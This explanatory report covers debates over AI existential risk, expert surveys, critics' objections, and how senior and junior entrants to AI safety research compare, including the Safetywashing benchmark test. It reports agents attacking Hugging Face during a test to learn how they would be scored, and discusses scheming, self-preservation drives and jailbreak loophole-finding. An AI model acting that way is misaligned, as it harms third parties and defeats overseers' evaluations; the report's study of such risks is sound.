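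Professors who become famous for their warnings are also misquoted. In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported this as a claim that there is a 10% chance. In 2023, the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, words he says he never used. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities on doing something useful. Colleagues who see only the headlines may think less of a professor who spoke carefully.

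### Why experts disagree

In interviews in 2022, Vael Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk to around 100 AI experts and asked what they thought. Field (2025) recounts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical writing. If so, colleagues may be more receptive to a warning from a professor in their own field.

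Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of these interviews and turned them into nine statements. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS conference authors, and 111 (10%) responded, two-thirds of them academics. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both, which is consistent if they think the danger is real but smaller than people generally claim.

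The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people could always turn off, and the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and acquire resources.

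Field concludes that better explanations of such ideas would help. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern may have come before their knowledge. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship where Field worked. They made up 9% of respondents, roughly ten people, and would strengthen any link between knowing the terms and being worried.

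Bengio thinks researchers look for reassuring arguments because most of them want to see themselves as good people whose work benefits society, and accepting that the work might contribute to a disaster threatens that self-image. He says this applies to him too, and warns that people on both sides, including those who have publicly predicted disaster, can become attached to a position and notice only the evidence that supports it.

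Self-image may influence how many people judge the danger, but this doesn't show who is right, since a researcher can reach a correct conclusion for self-serving reasons. If self-image were the main cause, the people who build the most powerful systems should be among the least worried, yet several of them have given high estimates of the risk. Safety staff at AI companies are a partial exception, because their jobs seem more important if the danger is great.

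Bengio also points to a disagreement about what it means to be cautious. In 1939, Enrico Fermi thought there was a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and considered it conservative to play that down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative choice was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Scientists writing papers should follow Fermi and avoid claims that the evidence doesn't support, but a government deciding whether to prepare should follow Szilard. A professor who urges precautions to an audience that expects Fermi's kind of caution may seem unscientific, even if they agree on the probability.

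### The critics and the replies

Andrew Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars", because the problem was far away. Researchers' forecasts have since made that comparison less apt. In 2016, respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected an even chance by 2061 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. By December 2024, respondents had moved that date to 2042. However, they gave 2098 when asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing.

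Ng's objection had changed by *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), where he wrote that he couldn't see how AI would cause extinction at all, and that its real problems were things like bias, inaccurate outputs and lost jobs. He promised to talk to people who might explain it. Krueger's account to the MPs offers one possible explanation, which is that developers can only approximately give AI systems the goals they intend, and even a small error could lead a superintelligent system to use the resources people need to survive. It assumes that the system will have goals and enough power to act on them, which many of Ng's allies doubt.

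That doubt is probably the best argument for an estimate as low as LeCun's. If AI remains a tool with no aims of its own, it has no reason to resist people. Russell's argument about the off switch is one reply, because it doesn't depend on a survival instinct. During a test in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, mainly to find out how the test would score them. The attack suggests that systems can pursue a task in harmful ways without hostile intent, though it does not show that they would try to avoid shutdown.

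Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accepted that AI might one day destroy humanity but denied that preventing this should be a global priority. They argued that a person misusing AI could cause the same harm as a rogue system, and much sooner, and that existing systems were already causing harm and would worsen inequality. In their view, the company leaders who had signed the statement were best placed to use AI to gain wealth and power, and the regulations these leaders proposed would strengthen their position. They added that the companies should shut down their data centres if signatories really believed that current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone.

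The point about company leaders is good, but it applies much more to Altman than to a professor such as Russell, who has no AI company to protect. Krueger wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligent AI, which is unlikely to entrench them. The Center for AI Safety answered the worry about distraction by saying that governing AI would require work on many problems. Lazar and colleagues also assumed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off, but Krueger has since told MPs that he expects superintelligent AI in about five years if nobody intervenes, so for him the danger is urgent as well as important.

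The most useful criticism for researchers is about how they study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. In the 1970s, several teams claimed that apes they had taught to sign could use language, but critics later argued that the animals were often imitating or responding to their trainers. A group of researchers quoted in Transformer fear that work on scheming could repeat this mistake. They note that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers, and that people who already expect AI to misbehave may read too much into ambiguous results.

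The critics want stricter experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously, so safety researchers can accept nearly all of their criticism. Researchers could include a control condition in which the model has no reason to deceive anyone, and ask people who don't know the hypothesis to rate the transcripts. The Hugging Face attack has made it harder to dismiss worrying behaviour as something that appears only in contrived tests. But researchers who infer what hundreds of agents were trying to do from their messages could still easily see what they expect to see.

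### Reception in late 2026

Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reported that people who predicted disaster had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the attack. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and his warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 drew more than 24 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, Aaronson's former student, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

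Palisade Research, a non-profit, published on-camera interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind estimated the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50%. The interviewees are not typical, since Palisade found them through its own contacts and safety teams are overrepresented, as it admits in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

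Leading AI researchers published a joint paper calling on politicians to oversee AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*. In September, the Centre for the Governance of AI published a working paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. Researchers such as Hubinger and Nanda work at companies that build the newest systems, so colleagues will find it harder to attribute their warnings to a misunderstanding of AI research. A professor who makes the same argument can now cite these researchers.

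Most academics still do not see rogue AI as the main danger. Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 AI researchers in early October. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. But 38% thought the greatest danger of the next ten years was malicious use by people, and 28% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

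Professors now express very different views in public about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates, from 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Others thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was very weak, and some declined to give a number because they thought nobody knew enough to give one.

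## How senior entrants compare with junior recruits

A funder who wants more AI safety research can try to interest established researchers in the subject or train people at the start of their careers. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes, reports that at least $70 million has gone into talent programmes. It cites a review's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026 alone. The same review found the field short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grant-makers. If that is right, one more senior entrant may be worth more than one more junior recruit, but neither senior nor junior programmes have measured their effects well.

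### Programmes for established researchers

The research organisation FAR.AI runs a series of Alignment Workshops. The first drew 80 machine learning researchers to San Francisco in February 2023, according to *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* reports 149 participants that December, and *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports more than 300 in 2025.

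These figures show growing interest, but many participants came from companies and non-profits, and some already worked on safety. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* records that Stuart Russell and Jan Leike spoke there. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises the talks but gives no figures on what participants did next. There appears to be no published count of professors who changed their research after attending.

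Between December 2023 and June 2025, the non-profit Arkose held one-on-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals, including professors, doctoral students and engineers. Calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and nearly everyone had only one. Arkose found many of these people by emailing authors from three leading conferences, about 2.3% of whom responded. By Arkose's own assessment, 46% of the people it reached by email knew nothing about AI safety beforehand. With professors, it often discussed open grants and stressed that safety papers could appear at top conferences.

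About half of the participants gave feedback straight after their call with Arkose, and 78% of those said it had sped up their involvement in safety. That is roughly 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to. Most expected to gain little time. In an earlier batch of 86 replies, 62% expected to gain up to three months, and three people (3.5%) expected a significant change of trajectory. These answers were predictions, because nobody had yet had time to act.

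There is little evidence of later effects, because Arkose received only 12 replies to its six-month survey after 223 calls. Five of the 12 had applied for jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Arkose estimated that each call cost about $1,000. The calls therefore cost about $74,000 for each person who did new research if those three were the only ones, or about $4,000 if the 12 were typical. Even the higher figure is less than the $80,000 that a doctoral student might cost for a year. But "new research" could mean one paper, and Arkose worried that a mid-career change of direction was too much to expect after so little contact. It closed in 2025 because it could not find funding.

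Vael Gates, who founded Arkose, got a much better response to the 2022 interviews with AI researchers. Gates wrote to 86 of the 97 interviewees five or six months later and heard back from 82, according to *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*. Of these, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. None of the people who acted had said in the interview that they would be interested in alignment research, so a professor's stated interest may be a poor guide to what they will do.

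In Gates's conversations with researchers, those with more highly cited work were more likely to accept the arguments for AI risk, but no more willing to work on alignment. When Gates asked what would make them start, they wanted to hear about projects close to their existing skills. Gates followed up before ChatGPT came out, so its release can't explain the changes seen after the conversations. But there was no comparison group of similar researchers who hadn't had the conversation, so it's unclear whether the conversations caused them.

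The Center for AI Safety tried a longer programme in 2023, when it brought academic philosophers to San Francisco for seven months. The fellows ranged from doctoral students to professors. Philosophers need no computing and can write a paper in seven months, so the format suited them better than it would suit someone with a laboratory. There appears to be no published comparison between the fellows and unsuccessful applicants.

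### What MATS has measured

MATS publishes much more about its results. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people, or 46%, replied. Among them, 49% were working or interning on aligning or controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The combined share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply had stayed in the field, to 90%, if all of them had.

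Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post. MATS also reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but this figure combines people who thought that likely with people who thought it only possible.

Some fellows would have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. In the following cohort, 24% told MATS they might otherwise have spent the winter on alignment research without a mentor. According to the audit, MATS may partly be measuring its skill at choosing people who were already moving into the field.

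None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published data on a comparison group. The audit suggests using applicants who narrowly missed a place as the comparison. If a programme accepts everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants who score 69 and 71 should be nearly equally able, so a large difference in their later careers would probably come from the programme. The cohorts are small, so several programmes would need to combine their data.

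MATS replied that its main aim is to speed up talented people's careers, whether or not they would have entered the field eventually. It opposed choosing fellows at random because, with perhaps a few years left before human-level AI, even a slightly weaker cohort would be a significant loss. That objection doesn't apply to comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, which would not change who is selected.

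| Programme | Who evaluated it | What they measured | Missing comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Workshops | FAR.AI | Attendance | People who were invited but did not attend |
| Arkose calls | Arkose | Participants' estimates of time gained, and 12 later replies | Similar researchers who received no email |
| 2022 interviews | Gates | Beliefs and new actions after five or six months | Similar researchers without an interview |
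| Philosophy fellowship | No published outcome study found | | Unsuccessful applicants |
| MATS | MATS | Jobs, publications and alumni's views of its influence | Applicants who narrowly missed a place |

Arkose could have emailed a random selection of conference authors and compared their later papers with those of the rest, but a convincing test would need tens of thousands of names. If 2.3% of those emailed took a call and 15% of those who took one did something new, as in Gates's interviews, the emails would affect only about three or four people in every thousand.

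### The two groups compared

Much of the comparison is based on opinion, as marked in the table. The figures for junior recruits come mainly from MATS, whose fellows are probably more able than most junior recruits.

| | Senior entrant | Junior recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time on safety | Varies widely; no published average | Full time during a MATS fellowship |
| Time to first safety paper | Aaronson had a theorem within five months; no published average | 73% of respondents from the winter 2024–25 cohort had published by the third quarter of 2025 |
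| Engineering skill with current models | Often weaker, especially among theorists (opinion) | Often stronger (opinion) |
| Ability to supervise | Experienced, but may not know the new subject (opinion) | Limited at first (opinion) |
| Access to grants and policymakers | Usually better (opinion) | Usually depends on a mentor or employer (opinion) |
| Cost to a funder | From about $63,000 a year for an average 2015 award to $550,000 for Aaronson's group | About $30,000 for ten weeks' stipend and computing, plus housing, meals and travel |
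| How many stay | Unknown | Between 36% and 90% of early MATS alumni |

The 73% publication figure comes from a later MATS survey and is probably too high for the whole cohort, because the survey attracted alumni who were doing well. In the same survey, only 36% of respondents from the next cohort, which had barely finished, reported a publication. The cost figure uses the terms MATS offered for autumn 2026, which were $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 for computing.

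Some evidence supports the opinions about engineering. For experimental projects in 2026, MATS based half of an applicant's score on research skills and 35% on technical execution, mostly machine learning and software engineering. Professors aren't tested this way. At the London workshop, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals for alignment were disconnected from how developers train and deploy models. He wanted theorists to make testable predictions and account for the cost of computing. A student who is a good engineer can help a professor do this.

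MATS alumni got the least from mentors who were very busy or had little mentoring experience. A professor who spends one afternoon a week on safety may be an experienced supervisor but still be too busy to mentor well.

A senior entrant's record should also help a funder predict what they will do, even though it comes from another subject. Junior recruits are harder to judge. The audit cites a senior researcher who looked back at early ratings of 60 junior safety researchers and found that one of the two who went on to do best had initially been rated "below average".

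### A professor with four students

In an invented example, a full-time junior researcher produces one unit of safety research a year. A professor spends a third of their time on safety, all of it supervising four doctoral students. Because the students also have courses and teaching, each would produce 0.5 units a year under an expert. This professor is new to the subject, so each produces 0.4, and the group produces 1.6.

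But some of the students might have found an expert to supervise them on safety anyway. For each of those students, the professor's involvement leaves the field 0.1 units worse off.

| Students who would have worked on safety anyway | Units the professor adds each year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| One | 1.1 |
| Two | 0.6 |
| Three | 0.1 |
| Four | −0.4 |

The junior researcher adds a full unit only if they would otherwise have left the field and nobody equally good would have taken their job. In that case, the professor adds more only if at most one of the four students was already going into AI safety. If there was a 50% chance that someone else would have done the junior researcher's work just as well, the junior researcher adds 0.5 units, and the professor adds more even if two of the students were already going into AI safety.

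A professor who switches to AI safety has an advantage over a junior recruit, because the switch turns an unrelated post into a safety post. A junior recruit hired by a safety organisation often takes a job that another candidate would have filled.

Cost can reverse the result. At $80,000 each, the four students cost $320,000 a year. If the junior researcher costs $120,000 and adds a full unit, the professor's group is better value only if it costs the funder less than $192,000, even when all four students are new to safety. The university or other grants would therefore have to pay more than 40% of the students' costs. This is plausible if the professor already has funding, but unlikely if the group needs the safety grant to keep going.

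The example covers a single year. Over a longer period, the professor can supervise more students, some of whom will go on to supervise others. Someone who thinks only the next two years matter should prefer the junior researcher, who can start full time immediately. The result also depends on the students doing real safety research. If half of their output is the professor's old work relabeled as safety research, the group's contribution falls from 1.6 units to 0.8.

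### Relabelling and the "Safetywashing" test

Senior entrants have more opportunity than junior recruits to relabel existing work as safety research, because they have more existing work. A funder can check for this by comparing a professor's plans from before and after the move to see whether any experiment, data set or measure of success has changed.

Researchers can also relabel progress in capability as progress in safety. A training method that makes a model generally more capable may also raise its score on a safety benchmark, a standard test meant to measure some aspect of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often safety benchmarks merely track general capability. They took dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into one capability score for each model, using the weighted sum that best captured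 the differences between models. Then they checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

A rank correlation measures this agreement:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a truthfulness benchmark, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, so the benchmark adds little information beyond the capability score. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 on a test of resistance to harmful requests, Σd² is 14 and the correlation is only 0.3.

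In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. Tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) correlated with capability much less. On a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, more capable models tended to do worse. They concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models get better.

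More recent work supports that advice in some areas. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes results from Stephan Rabanser of Princeton, who found that models' accuracy had climbed steadily while their reliability had hardly improved. Reliability here includes giving consistent answers to reworded requests. A professor who makes models more reliable is therefore unlikely to be relabelling a general capability gain as safety work.

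But a strong correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is useless. At the same workshop, Iulian Serban of LawZero presented Scientist AI, which his group reports becomes more honest as it becomes more capable. An honesty benchmark for such systems would correlate with capability even if the honesty were real. The correlation can also depend on how hard the test is. Changyi Li of Fudan University found that more capable models refuse obviously harmful requests more reliably, but are better at finding loopholes when the harm is hidden in a realistic task. A benchmark of obvious requests would not detect the loophole-finding.

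The test also applies only to work with a benchmark. It could show that a machine learning professor's claimed safety gain would appear in any larger model, but it can't be used to evaluate the off-switch game or a theorem about random neural networks. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether those results would help with a real safety problem.

### Borrowed agendas among junior recruits

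Junior recruits have little earlier work to relabel as AI safety, but they may adopt a mentor's research agenda without questioning it. At MATS, applicants choose which mentors to apply to, and the mentors rank them. One alumnus said the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". This saves a beginner months of reading, but if the mentor is wrong about which problems matter, the beginner probably will be too.

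Recruits can all take up the same fashionable research topic. Transformer reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Hendrycks has his own research priorities, so he is not a neutral judge. But a few donors pay for many of the training programmes, which makes it easier for one agenda to spread across them.

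Recruits who learn AI safety mainly from other safety researchers may rediscover methods already known in an older field, as language researchers have complained. A professor from that field could often prevent this by reading a two-page project plan. But a professor with thirty years in one subject can be just as attached to an agenda as a recruit, though usually a different one. Having both kinds of people on a project makes it more likely that someone will object.

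A study could compare fellows' papers three years after a programme with their mentors' papers. Applicants choose mentors they already agree with, so some similarity would be natural. The study would therefore also need to include applicants who wanted the same mentor but narrowly missed a place.

Some alumni have gone on to work independently. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he runs, would not exist without MATS. Junior people can also influence senior ones. Another alumnus told MATS that they had interested more people at their university in alignment, and that their adviser was about to teach a course on safety.
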